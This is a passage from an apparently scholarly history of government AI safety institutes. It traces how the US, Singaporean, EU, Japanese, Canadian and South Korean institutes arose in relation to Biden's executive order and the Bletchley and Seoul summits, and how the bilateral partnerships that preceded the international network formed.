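Biden's order established a White House AI Council, directed the homeland security secretary to form an AI Safety and Security Board, and provided for task forces on AI in health care and on recruiting AI specialists. It did not include an AI safety institute, though one would have fitted easily among these bodies. Officials may not yet have settled on one, they may have been holding the announcement for London, or Raimondo may not have needed a presidential order to open a new unit inside an agency she oversaw.

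### The announcement in Britain

Harris announced the institute on 1 November at the American embassy in London, and Raimondo announced it at Bletchley Park the same day. Officials described its status differently. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Harris said that she and Biden "have established" it. The White House's fact sheet for her trip, *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), states that the government "is establishing" it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) used the future tense, which was the most accurate because officials had not yet announced a director or a budget.

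Harris, the Commerce Department and NIST all tied the institute to American policy, and none of them gave the Bletchley Declaration as a reason for it. Harris presented it "in addition" to the executive order. The Commerce Department said the institute would "support the responsibilities" that Biden had assigned to the department two days earlier. NIST called the institute and a planned consortium of outside partners "part of NIST's response" to the order.

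Raimondo came closest to crediting Britain, though she also cited the domestic mandate. In a single sentence of *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) welcomed the launch of the British institute and announced that the United States would create "its own", inside NIST, "to fulfill priorities of the Executive Order".

The institute's announced work can be compared with what Biden had already ordered.

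| Task in the executive order | Task announced for the institute on 1–2 November |
|---|---|
| Guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities | Guidelines, tools and benchmarks for evaluating and mitigating dangerous capabilities |
| Procedures that enable developers to red-team their models | Standards for testing, and evaluations "including red-teaming" |
| Testing environments, with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | Testing environments for researchers |
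| A report and guidance on authenticating and labelling AI-made content | Standards for authenticating AI-made content |
| A plan for international engagement on AI standards | Cooperation with similar institutes in allied countries, including Britain's |

Almost everything in the right column has a counterpart in the left. The main addition is in the red-teaming row. In the order, Biden told NIST to write procedures so that developers could test their models. Two days later, the White House said the institute would also conduct evaluations. The Commerce Department also stressed "evaluating the most advanced AI models". This addition to the order is the part of the American plan that most resembles the British institute, whose central idea was testing by government staff.

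That resemblance suggests that the Americans may have borrowed the idea, but it doesn't prove it. An initiative on "evaluating and auditing" could by itself have led NIST into testing, and the companies had promised outside testing in July. Raimondo talked mostly about standards and test environments.

### Whether the order created the institute

News reports differed on who had founded the institute. Infosecurity Magazine's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches US AI Safety Institute* credited the Commerce Department. Bloomberg's *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023) listed it among the steps the White House was taking. Landers and Barr's ABC News report, *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (2023), described Biden's AI plan as including a Commerce Department "task force" to study emerging trends. The order provides for no such task force,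 so Landers and Barr probably meant the institute.

Officials later made the distinction harder to see. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) lists the institute both among the department's achievements since Biden signed the order and among the initiatives that Harris and Raimondo unveiled in Britain.

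The order set the tasks, and the executive branch made the administrative decision to give them to a separate institute. Biden could not have made new law. As Nover explains in *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*, an article for GZERO Media, a president can only direct departments to act under existing statutes. Under its closing provisions, the order is implemented subject to available funds and creates no rights enforceable in court.

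The institute thus had no statute of its own, and no presidential order had established it. Its legal position resembled the British institute's, except that its parent agency, NIST, has a basis in legislation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute continued, under a new name from June, which confirms that the order and the institute were legally separate.

### Months of preparation, and a release date near the summit

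Officials traced the drafting of the order to the spring of 2023. White House aides told Landers and Barr that Biden saw a demonstration of ChatGPT in April, along with fake images of himself and his dog. In the profile, Reed recalled meeting that spring with Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and Harris's colleagues at the Center for Humane Technology. The meeting strengthened Reed's view that generative AI could disrupt American life. He later chaired meetings of senior officials on AI, which the White House scheduled three times a week. Raimondo took part in some of them.

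Months of meetings preceded the drafting of the order, according to the Associated Press report *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023). Biden's science advisers and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. By September, the White House was saying publicly that it "is developing an Executive Order", according to the news site CoinGeek.

Aides gave most of these interviews in the week of the release, when they wanted the order to look carefully considered. The September statement is better evidence because the White House made it before the order existed. But it came after Britain had announced the summit, so it cannot show that the idea of an order predated the announcement. The evidence for an earlier origin is the White House's work on AI in April and May, before Sunak came to Washington on 7 June, and that work could have ended without an order.

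The order's breadth is stronger evidence that it was independent of the Bletchley summit. It also covers immigration, civil rights, patents, health care, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The summit's agenda concerned frontier risks, so a White House writing mainly for that audience would have had no reason to include most of these subjects.

On 25 October, however, Axios' *AI executive order expected Monday* (2023) described the order's release as "timed just before" Harris's trip to the summit. The White House declined to comment. Biden finished the text the next day, at a meeting with aides that Boak and O'Brien say lasted 70 minutes instead of the planned 30, and signed it on 30 October.

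In its fact sheet on the order, the White House said its actions would "support and complement" the British summit, Japan's work in the G7, India's chairmanship of an AI partnership and discussions at the United Nations. The G7 issued its code of conduct on the day Biden signed the order, so the summit may not have been the only reason for choosing that date.

Reed's group would very probably have produced an order in 2023 or early 2024 without Bletchley, but the White House very probably chose 30 October because Harris was about to speak in London. The short gap between the last review and the signing suggests that officials were working to a deadline. If the summit sped up the order, it probably did so by weeks, though no published draft or schedule shows a later target date.

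### Whether Britain's plan prompted the American one

Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October, six days before Harris announced the American one. In *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*, Stickings (2023) described the American institute as an imitation of Sunak's move. The order of the announcements and the institutes' shared name suggest the same.

An unnamed British official gave a different account in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), saying the United States had told Britain months earlier that it planned to open its own institute, and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. An American official said the administration had worked very closely with Britain on the summit and the policy announcements.

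If the British official was right, the American plan cannot have been a reply to Sunak's speech. The official was trying to quiet talk of a quarrel, which is a reason for caution. But the remark also weakened the Sunak government's favoured claim that other countries had followed Britain's lead, so the official had some reason not to invent it. It also fits the White House's 26 October announcement of Harris's trip, *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (Allen, 2023), which promised a major speech on 1 November about the "steps we are taking" on AI. If the US government had decided to answer Sunak only on 26 October, it would have had less than a week to agree on an institute.

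The official's account would also explain why the order doesn't mention an institute. If American officials already had one in mind while drafting, they deliberately left it out so that Harris and Raimondo could announce it. Otherwise the plan may have been looser than the official suggested, perhaps an intention to give NIST some kind of testing centre, with the name and details not yet decided.

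Even so, an American plan that was months old would not be independent of Britain. Sunak sought Biden's support for the summit in June, the month in which the British taskforce turned towards safety research, and the two governments were talking from then on. Either side could have taken the idea from the other. The White House wrote of the "UK's planned AI Safety Institute" and used matching abbreviations for the two bodies, which looks like coordination. Nothing in the order's wording would naturally have led American officials to the same title, so the shared name probably came partly from those talks.

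### The claim that Washington upstaged London

The American announcements irritated some observers in Britain. Anand Menon, who directs the research centre UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing insensitive. Harris gave her speech away from Bletchley Park, which let it get more press attention, and her team was pleased with the coverage. Raimondo told the summit that countries needed global solutions but that "we will compete as nations".

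Others thought the order itself had drawn attention away from the summit. Gary Marcus, an AI entrepreneur, said in the BBC's *US announces 'strongest global action yet' on AI safety* that the order seemed more ambitious than the summit, which he thought had narrowed its focus to long-term risk. Nover wrote that the order gave people "something more to pore over". In the BBC report, Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House said the summit appeared under a heading about American leadership, and he took this as a sign that Washington knew it was the "big player". He attributed that passage to the order, but it comes from the fact sheet, and the order does not mention the summit.

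Sunak called the American institute "a very welcome development" and said close cooperation between the two institutes was what he had wanted from the summit, though he could hardly have said otherwise in public. If his officials had known about the institute for months, the announcement did not take them by surprise. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (2023), from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, counted the American institute as a partner for Britain's while noting the debate about whether the Americans had upstaged the British.

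The complaint is fair as far as the publicity goes. The White House released its most important AI policy on the eve of another government's summit, and Harris spoke elsewhere on the summit's opening day. But as far as the evidence shows, the White House did not catch Britain off guard by taking the institute idea. The dispute matters to the institute's origins chiefly because both sides agreed that Washington had planned its announcements around the summit. This supports Belfield's view that governments use summits as occasions to announce their own news.

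### Building the institute in 2024

The institute was still mostly a plan when Harris announced it. NIST's first practical step, on 2 November, was to invite outside organisations into the consortium. It asked them for expertise, models, data, infrastructure or space for visiting researchers, and gave them a month to express interest. At its workshop on 17 November, the opening speaker credited the Risk Management Framework and Biden's order with preparing the way, according to NIST (2023).

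The consortium began work in February 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* listed more than 200 companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies as members. Raimondo said the consortium would contribute to the priorities in the order, such as guidelines for red-teaming, evaluation and watermarking. It had about 280 members by the autumn.

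The institute's leaders had ties to both the executive order and the British taskforce. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, came in February from the White House, where she had worked on the order. Two months later Raimondo made Paul Christiano, who had sat on the taskforce's advisory board, head of AI safety. His appointment is weak evidence that the British and American efforts shared people as well as a name, though both governments were recruiting from the same small field.

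American officials announced no budget for the institute on 1 and 2 November, whereas Sunak could point to £100 million. Neither the executive order nor the summit could supply funds. Congress first funded the institute in March 2024, when it allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on setting it up, a modest sum for a body that Commerce said would lead the government's work on AI safety.

The institute also took most of a year to gain access to companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in August 2024 on research, testing and evaluation. By late October the Commerce Department reported that the institute had completed its first test of a new model before release. Both companies had made the July 2023 commitments to the White House and joined the Bletchley statement on testing. The agreements could have grown out of either, and another government body could have signed them.

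One result of Bletchley was a formal partnership between the two institutes, to which Raimondo committed the United States in her remarks there. On 1 April 2024 she and Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding, under which the institutes would develop tests together, share information and exchange staff. In her speech at the signing, *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, she called it "the culmination of that commitment". The Declaration that governments released on the day of her Bletchley remarks does not mention the commitment. The meeting gave her a reason and an audience for the promise, but two institutes with the same task might well have worked together anyway.

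In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI that made the institute central to the government's testing of advanced models and had it work with the intelligence agencies. This gave the institute, by name, a role that the executive order had not given it a year earlier. The memorandum came from domestic security policy, and the Commerce Department presented it as an achievement under the order.

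### How much the summit contributed

NIST's tasks predate the Declaration, and the summit had little effect on their content. NIST was working on AI risk before 2023, the companies had promised in July to have their systems tested by outsiders, and Reed's group had spent months on an order that covered much more than frontier AI. Even if the White House hurried the last weeks of drafting because of the summit, NIST's assignments would very probably have been much the same without it.

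The institute did not exist in any useful sense before the Declaration. Harris and Raimondo announced it on the day governments released the text, and it acquired a director, a budget and company agreements during 2024. But officials had decided to create it before the announcement, months earlier if the British official's account is accurate and at least some days earlier if it is not. The Declaration therefore could not have caused that decision, and officials never claimed that it had.

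The summit very probably set the date of the institute's announcement, and British and American officials both described it that way. It probably also influenced the institute's name, and perhaps the idea that government staff should test models themselves. Without Bletchley, NIST would still have had its July 2024 deadline and could have met it through its existing laboratories and working groups. The executive order did not require a separate institute, so that is the part of the American effort that the summit could plausibly have created.

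Biden's order appears to have set the institute's work, while the Bletchley summit provided the occasion to announce it and probably shaped part of its form. The Declaration's line on "public sector capability" endorsed an American plan that was already public when delegates agreed to the Declaration, or became public within hours. A memo from the summer of 2023 would strengthen the case that the summit created the institute if it showed American officials proposing one because Britain was hosting a summit. It would suggest that the plan was independent of the summit if it showed them planning an institute before June.

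## Institutes in Singapore, the European Union, Japan, Canada and South Korea

Britain and the United States had decided on their institutes before the Bletchley Declaration came out, so its text could not have prompted either decision. Going by the dates, it could have prompted the next five. Singapore, the European Union, Japan, Canada and South Korea had all agreed to the Declaration, and they named or founded their institutes after November 2023. Singapore and the EU gave the role to programmes they had begun before Bletchley, while the other three founded new bodies.

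### Singapore's Digital Trust Centre

Singapore's institute is the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre that the government launched on 1 June 2022, about 17 months before Bletchley. Josephine Teo, the minister for communications and information, announced it at a technology conference, according to *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy. The centre would lead the country's research on "trust technologies", a broad term for tools that protect privacy, verify identity or make systems fairer and safer. iTnews Asia's *Singapore launches centre to research digital trust technologies* reported that IMDA and the National Research Foundation were investing S$50 million in it under an existing national research plan.

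Nanyang Technological University hosts the centre. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page lists the centre's goals, which include supporting university research, helping companies develop products, training 100 researchers and letting businesses try out trust technologies on data-sharing problems. None of these goals is specific to frontier AI. But Singapore did have some experience of AI governance. At the same 2022 event, the government presented A.I. Verify, its project with foreign partners on AI standards. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a brief by the think tank Centre for Future Generations based on published sources and interviews, traces Singapore's approach to a model from 2019.

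IMDA made the Digital Trust Centre Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's notice *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). Leaders had adopted the Seoul Declaration the day before, and ministers issued their own statement on 22 May. The summit almost certainly explains the date, because the leaders had just stated an ambition for a network of institutes in the Declaration's annex, and Singapore needed a body to represent it. IMDA can hardly have chosen one overnight, so it probably prepared the designation while officials were still negotiating the text.

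The designation gave the centre, which had worked on data-sharing problems in 2022, a title and a clearer focus on testing AI. IMDA is now responsible for policy and for relations with other institutes, while the centre does the technical work. Their tests now cover AI in several languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. For example, they tested with South Korea's institute whether agents leak data during routine tasks.

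The centre's funding did not change in the same way. The Singapore AI Safety Institute still lists the S$50 million grant that began in October 2022 as the centre's funding source, and it mentions no later grant. The Centre for Future Generations noted in 2024 that nobody outside knew how much of the grant was left. If the government had seen the Seoul Declaration as a reason to build new capacity, it would probably have announced some funding with the title.

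Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared seven AI safety institutes in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* and concluded that Singapore had repurposed an existing body. They could not tell whether that body now worked like the British or American institute. The change attracted little notice abroad. In *Global AI Safety Institutes*, a review for a South Korean policy institute, Yoo, Noh and colleagues (2024) described a different organisation in their entry on Singapore. It was an AI institute at the National University of Singapore.

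The British government nevertheless said that the United States, Japan and Singapore had "since set up similar institutes" (Research Professional News, 2024). Singapore had adopted the title since then, but its centre was older than the British institute and the taskforce before it. Singapore relabelled the centre and changed some of its work. The Seoul Declaration easily endorsed this, because the leaders supported efforts to "create or expand" research programmes as well as institutes.

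### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Office represents the EU among the safety institutes, but its main job is to enforce the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, and the legislation was well advanced when Britain announced its summit. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments reached a provisional agreement on the night of 8 December 2023.

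The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) followed about six weeks later. Legislators were still examining the agreed text, and Agence Europe's *European Commission prepares to establish future ‘European Artificial Intelligence Office’* reported that the Commission had acted in line with that text's provisions. The decision took effect on 21 February, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The EU AI Office Is Established*. Araujo and colleagues place the launch after the Act was enacted, but the Commission moved before the final vote so that it would have an enforcer ready.

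The office's tasks also link it to the Act. AALEP's *The European Artificial Intelligence Office*, which reproduces part of the decision, lists implementing and enforcing the forthcoming regulation first. The additional tasks include contributing to a coherent EU approach to "international initiatives on AI". The office therefore had a general mandate to work with other governments four months before Seoul, though not the role of a safety institute.

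Negotiators agreed on the AI Act five weeks after Bletchley, so the summit might have influenced their views on the most capable models. But the Commission would have needed staff to enforce the Act regardless of the summit. The AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy. Because it is based in EU law, it is the only one of the five institutes with powers over companies.

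The Centre for Future Generations says the Commission gave the office its "Safety Institute duties" only when governments announced the network of institutes. It also reports that the office's initial €46.5 million came from existing budgets. If both are right, the Seoul summit gave the office an extra role after the Commission had founded and funded it for another purpose.

The AI Office does not seem to have gained specialists with its extra role at first. According to the Centre for Future Generations, it had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist more than 104 days after its launch. The British taskforce had published its first progress report within 81 days of its founding and had recruited well-known researchers by then. The think tank concluded that the AI Office "is not an AI Safety Institute" and suggested leaving safety research to a new European body.

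That verdict is somewhat harsh, since the office had a large new law to implement and the British taskforce did not. Araujo and colleagues treat the office as an equivalent because of its safety unit, its plans to evaluate general-purpose models and its technical dialogue with the American institute. Both views are compatible with the same account of its origins, in which the EU created the office to carry out its own legislation, and the summits endorsed that plan and gave it an international use.

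### Japan's decision in December 2023

Japan documented its reasons for creating an institute more fully than the other four. It held the G7 presidency in 2023 and that May launched the Hiroshima AI Process, the talks that led to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. The government's AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts, was also advising ministers on guidelines for companies.

The panel met on 7 November, five days after the Bletchley summit ended. The minutes, which Japan's Cabinet Office published as *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), record no proposal for an institute. Yasutoshi Nishimura, the economy minister, cited the summit and President Biden's executive order as signs of lively international debate. One expert said other countries were moving fast and Japan should go a step beyond its preliminary issues paper from May. Hideki Murai, the deputy chief cabinet secretary, also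 wanted to go further and promised another meeting by the end of the year.

The experts discussed how to make companies follow the guidelines, perhaps through outside audits or certification. Auditors would need agreed methods for testing AI, so Japan had a domestic reason to want a technical body. Officials did not present a plan for one at this meeting, though they may already have had one.

The proposal came on 14 December from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), a set of urgent recommendations on AI safety. The party's digital policy group argued that countries were already looking beyond rule-making, citing the British summit, the new British and American institutes, security guidelines from agencies in 18 countries, and Biden's order. The group asked the government to found a research institute "urgently", with experts in national security and cybersecurity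 as well as AI, that would work closely with the British and American institutes.

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida agreed to an institute a week later, at the panel's next meeting. The institute was not on the agenda for the 25-minute meeting, and Kishida announced it in his closing remarks. According to the minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office, *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), he said that Britain and the United States had founded AI safety research bodies, and that Japan needed one too, to work with them, study evaluation methods and help write standards. He wanted it to open by about January.

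The government's later documents give much the same reasons.

| Japanese document | Foreign institutes | Bletchley summit | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling party's recommendations, 14 December 2023 | British and American, as signs of progress and as partners | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Kishida's remarks, 21 December 2023 | British and American, as examples and as partners | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
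| Launch announcement, 14 February 2024 | British and American, as partners | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Cabinet Office paper on the institute's work, February 2024 | British and American, as examples and as partners | Mentioned as the occasion of the British announcement | Not mentioned |

The economy ministry's launch announcement, METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), gave "growing international interests about the AI safety" as the reason for the institute, a phrase broad enough to include Bletchley. The Cabinet Office's paper on the institute's work, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), is more specific. It says Japan founded its institute in the same way as the United States and Britain, and an annex describes the British institute and the American consortium.

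Other accounts add the G7 to the explanation. Yoo and colleagues write that Japan founded the institute on the occasion of both the British summit and the Hiroshima agreement. The institute's own timeline, in *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024), begins with the Hiroshima principles of October 2023 and lists the British summit second. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, likewise told the first meeting of the ministries involved that Japan had led a movement on AI safety since Hiroshima.

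The Hiroshima Process helps explain Kishida's interest in AI rules, but it had run for seven months without producing an institute. The Japanese government began discussing one publicly only after Britain and the United States had announced theirs. Given the timing and Kishida's own words, imitation is the best explanation.

### What Japan actually opened

Japan's institute has its own director and mandate, but it sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already certified the security of computer products. The agency's existing digital centre formed five teams to act as the institute's secretariat, and the head of that centre ran them. The Centre for Future Generations groups the institute with those that governments built "from the ground up", which is therefore only partly true.

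The director, Murakami, said at the ministries' meeting on 29 February that she would also continue to work as an executive at an insurance company, according to the minutes, Japan's Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回） 議事要旨* (2024). Sanae Takaichi, the minister for science and technology policy, asked the ministries to help staff the institute. Ten ministries and five public agencies had founded it jointly, according to Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025).

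Neither Kishida's remarks nor the launch announcement gave a budget for the institute. Japan had passed a supplementary budget in late November with about ¥300 billion for AI, but Takaichi said this money would support the development and use of AI as well as the response to its risks. Araujo and colleagues and the Centre for Future Generations both listed the institute's funding as unclear.

The first work programme was also modest. The institute planned to publish a Japanese translation of the American Risk Management Framework by the end of March, compare that framework with Japan's guidelines by May, and draft a red-teaming procedure by August. Officials had begun the comparison with the United States in January, before the institute opened, so the institute took over some work already under way.

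Kishida had moved quickly to announce an institute, but three months after its launch his government was still deciding what it would do. *AISI 海外出張報告* (2024), the Japanese Cabinet Office's account of the trip to the Seoul summit, reports that the institute was "currently" setting itself up and that Japanese officials had not been able to discuss specifics with other delegations. The officials explained their thinking on standards, tools and budgets but told the others that nothing was settled.

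The Bletchley summit probably sped up Japan's decision to found an institute by presenting the British and American institutes to ministers at the same time. There is no sign that the text of the Declaration had any effect. Without the summit, Japan might still have founded a similar body in 2024 or 2025, perhaps under another name, to support its guidelines for companies, since the Hiroshima work may eventually have required one. But the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that Kishida was following Britain and the United States.

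### Canada's institute in the 2024 budget

In April 2024, before Canada had a working AI safety institute, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced C$50 million for one as part of a package of AI spending. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the money was to last five years, which made the institute's budget smaller than the British institute's but more predictable than the American institute's.

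The safety institute's share of the package was about 2 per cent. SPRi (2024), the policy institute where Yoo works, put the total at about 2.4 trillion won, or roughly C$2.4 billion, and described it as investment in the AI industry. Yoo and colleagues report that Trudeau's government stressed Canada's need for AI safety and ethics research facilities that suited its own research community, and hoped the package as a whole would give the country a competitive advantage.

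Canada's decision came about six weeks before Seoul, so the Seoul Declaration could only have endorsed it. Bletchley is a more plausible influence. Canada had joined the safety-testing statement of 2 November 2023, which included a plan to invest in public testing and research, and five months later it announced new public money for that purpose. Of the five decisions, this one comes closest to what governments said at Bletchley they would do.

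The match does not show that Canada was carrying out the statement. Canada could have done that by expanding a university programme, but it chose the form and name that Britain and the United States had already used. Industrial policy would also have led Canada to spend money on AI in that budget even if it had not gone to Bletchley. A budget submission that cited the testing statement would be good evidence that the text had mattered.

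Canada's ties with Britain may be another reason for its choice. On 20 May, the day before the Seoul leaders' meeting, the two governments announced a partnership on the science of AI safety. Yoo and colleagues write that the two institutes would share expertise, exchange staff and work with the American institute on the safety of social systems that use AI. Britain also agreed to let the Canadian institute use British computing resources for joint research.

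The Canadian institute still had little public presence when it received these promises. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues wrote that Canada had started something similar to the first institutes but had given no public updates about it. A recognised title was evidently enough for a government to become a partner, and Canada had a good practical reason to adopt one.

Canada most likely copied the institute model and funded it through a domestic budget that had other aims. The summit may have sped up the decision, but there is little published evidence on this. Canada's case is the hardest of the five to classify because its government gave several reasons for the package without separating the institute from the rest.

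### South Korea as host and founder

Yoo and colleagues write that South Korea's government "made official" its plan for an institute at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, after Britain, the United States and Japan had opened theirs and Canada had announced its own. Two days after the leaders' meeting, Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024) reported that the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, planned to put the institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), an established research body.

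South Korea had been expanding its AI policy before the Seoul summit. On 4 April 2024 the science ministry announced an AI Strategy High-Level Council of 32 members, including specialists in AI ethics and safety. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the council aimed to improve infrastructure, advise on policy and build a competitive, secure AI industry. The council could have led to an institute, but its purpose was much wider than a safety institute's.

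South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, under Kim Myuhng-joo. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) described it as "a follow-up to the AI Seoul Summit". By then South Korea was a member of the international network, which had held its first meeting about a week earlier.

Among the five cases, only South Korea's institute cites a declaration as a guide to its work. On its recruitment page, *AISI Career*, the Korea AI Safety Institute says that it will lead on safety policy, run experiments and study new risks "in line with the Seoul Declaration". This is the best evidence in any of the five cases that a declaration's wording mattered after the summit.

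The recruitment page is still weak evidence about the institute's origin. "In line with" means that the institute's tasks are consistent with the Declaration, and the page is not a founding document. When Lee explained the plan in May, he spoke of rapid progress at companies such as OpenAI and Google and of public anxiety about the risks, and did not rely on the Declaration. As co-host, South Korea could influence the wording of the Declaration, so the text may have reflected the country's plan for an institute.

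The Seoul Declaration could not have caused South Korea's plan for an institute, because South Korea announced the institute at the same meeting where leaders adopted the Declaration. The leaders supported "existing and ongoing" efforts. If South Korean officials had their own plan in mind when they agreed to that phrase, they were endorsing a decision they had already made.

The summit itself is a much stronger candidate. Hosting gave the government a fixed date and the attention of the world's press. Chairing talks on a network of institutes without having one would have been awkward, especially when neighbouring Japan had one. The government also seems to have announced the institute before working out what the institute should do. As late as September 2024, Yoo and colleagues were studying the British, American and Japanese institutes to find suitable functions for the South Korean one,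 and wrote that the time had come to define its role.

The case that the summit created South Korea's institute depends most on the weeks before the summit. If the science ministry had drafted a plan for an institute in 2023, or before it knew that South Korea would host, the summit would have been only the occasion for it. South Korea also had the same reasons as Japan and Canada to follow Britain and the United States, and it might have done so a year later without a summit. In that case, the summit would have accelerated the institute rather than created it.

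On the published evidence, South Korea is nevertheless the closest of the five to a case where a summit created an institute. It had no existing programme to rename, it announced the institute at the Seoul summit, and both the press and the institute trace the institute's work to that summit. But South Korea, like Britain, had volunteered to host, so the pressure to have something to announce came from its own decision.

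### Copying an institute and carrying out a declaration

The Bletchley Declaration does not ask governments to set up institutes. A government that sets one up because Britain has one is copying Britain, which it could do without a summit, and is not carrying out the Declaration, even if it agreed to it a few weeks earlier. The two motives should be distinguishable by what a government cites. One carrying out a declaration would normally cite what it had agreed to do, while one copying another country would cite the foreign institute and borrow its name or tasks.

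Japan's documents fit the second pattern closely. The ruling party had asked for an institute, naming it with the ordinary Japanese words for "AI safety research institute". When Kishida announced it a week later, he used the English name "AI Safety Institute", spelled phonetically in Japanese characters, evidently so that foreign governments would recognise it.

Officials from other countries heard about the British and American institutes while in England or from news of the summit, so the summit may still have spread the model through publicity, even if nobody used the Declaration.

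Araujo and colleagues take a similar view of the first three institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, writing that all three were "heavily influenced by the process in the UK that culminated with the Bletchley summit". "Process" is the right word because it covers the taskforce and the preparations as well as the meeting. But the claim is too strong for the United States, where Biden's executive order had already set most of the institute's work. The three researchers also say that explaining why institutes emerged is beyond the scope of their paper.

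Governments could have had several reasons to copy the British and American institutes. Kishida gave a practical one: Japan needed a body to work with them. Once two large allies had set up institutes and begun to arrange joint tests and staff exchanges, other governments needed a counterpart to take part. Canada's partnership with Britain shows the benefit of having one. Singapore designated its institute the day after the leaders stated their ambition for a network, which suggests the same concern. The Seoul annex may therefore have had some influence, because governments learned from it that a network was coming.

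The Centre for Future Generations argues that rivalry led to more institutes, because each country wanted to shape international AI governance according to its own vision. Japan's emphasis on Hiroshima and South Korea's decision to announce an institute while hosting the Seoul summit give this some support. But countries that needed a counterpart to other countries' institutes would have behaved in much the same way, and governments are more likely to admit to that motive than to rivalry.

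A third possibility is that governments were responding separately to the same concern about systems like ChatGPT. That does not explain why they chose the same name, or why Japan's prime minister promised an institute within seven weeks of the British and American announcements when Japan had no earlier proposal for one.

These institutes mostly copied the name and general role, not the British emphasis on testing frontier models. Japan began with translations, standards and guidance, which is closer to the work of the American standards agency, and Singapore concentrated on languages and agents.

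When Kishida spoke in December 2023, the British institute had existed under that name for seven weeks and the American one still had no director. Japan was therefore following an example that was still mostly at the announcement stage and had not yet proven successful.

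## The international network of institutes and the international safety report

A government could copy the British institute without any international agreement. The summits also produced a network linking the institutes and a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, both of which needed several governments to take part. No government had a national version of either that a declaration could have endorsed, so they are the hardest cases for the view that the declarations only ratified existing plans. A series of agreements between pairs of governments preceded the network, and Sunak proposed the report six days before the Bletchley Declaration.

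### Partnerships between pairs of governments

Britain announced partnerships with Singapore and the United States alongside its institute. The partnership with Singapore was for joint work on safety testing, according to Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. The partnership with the United States was little more than a promise for some months, because the American institute was only a day old when the partnership was announced.

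Raimondo and Donelan made the promise more specific in the memorandum they signed on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes planned "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". Both governments also intended to make similar arrangements with other countries and to "develop linkages between countries on AI safety". Britain and the United States therefore already wanted to extend their partnership to other countries seven weeks before the Seoul summit, though they did not call it a network.

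Other agreements followed quickly. By the time the Seoul summit opened, the American institute had announced collaborations with its counterparts in Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore and with the EU's AI Office. Britain also formed partnerships with Canada and France, as CSIS noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). These ties linked seven of the network's ten eventual members, all except South Korea, Australia and Kenya.

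CSIS called the network "a logical next step" after these agreements. It argued that institutes working in pairs would duplicate research, and that without common definitions a company might have to prove a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions. Those are good reasons for a larger group, but governments can still sign agreements in pairs, as Britain and Singapore did in November 2024, the month the network first met. *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance*, published by Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, quotes the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that Britain was putting emphasis on the network "while also strengthening our own research partnerships".

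### Raimondo's plan and the Seoul annex

As the Seoul summit opened in May 2024, Raimondo announced that the Commerce Department and its institute would help launch "a global scientific network for AI safety". The American institute would host its counterparts later that year in the San Francisco area, where it had just opened an office, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. Her plan included a host and a rough date, which the annex to the Seoul Declaration lacked.

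It is hard to say whether the plan or the annex came first. The department described its plan as "building on" the understanding governments had reached in the annex, so its officials must have known the text when they wrote the announcement. American negotiators had also helped agree on that text. The plan and the annex probably came out of the same talks, and only the drafts would show which government first suggested a network.

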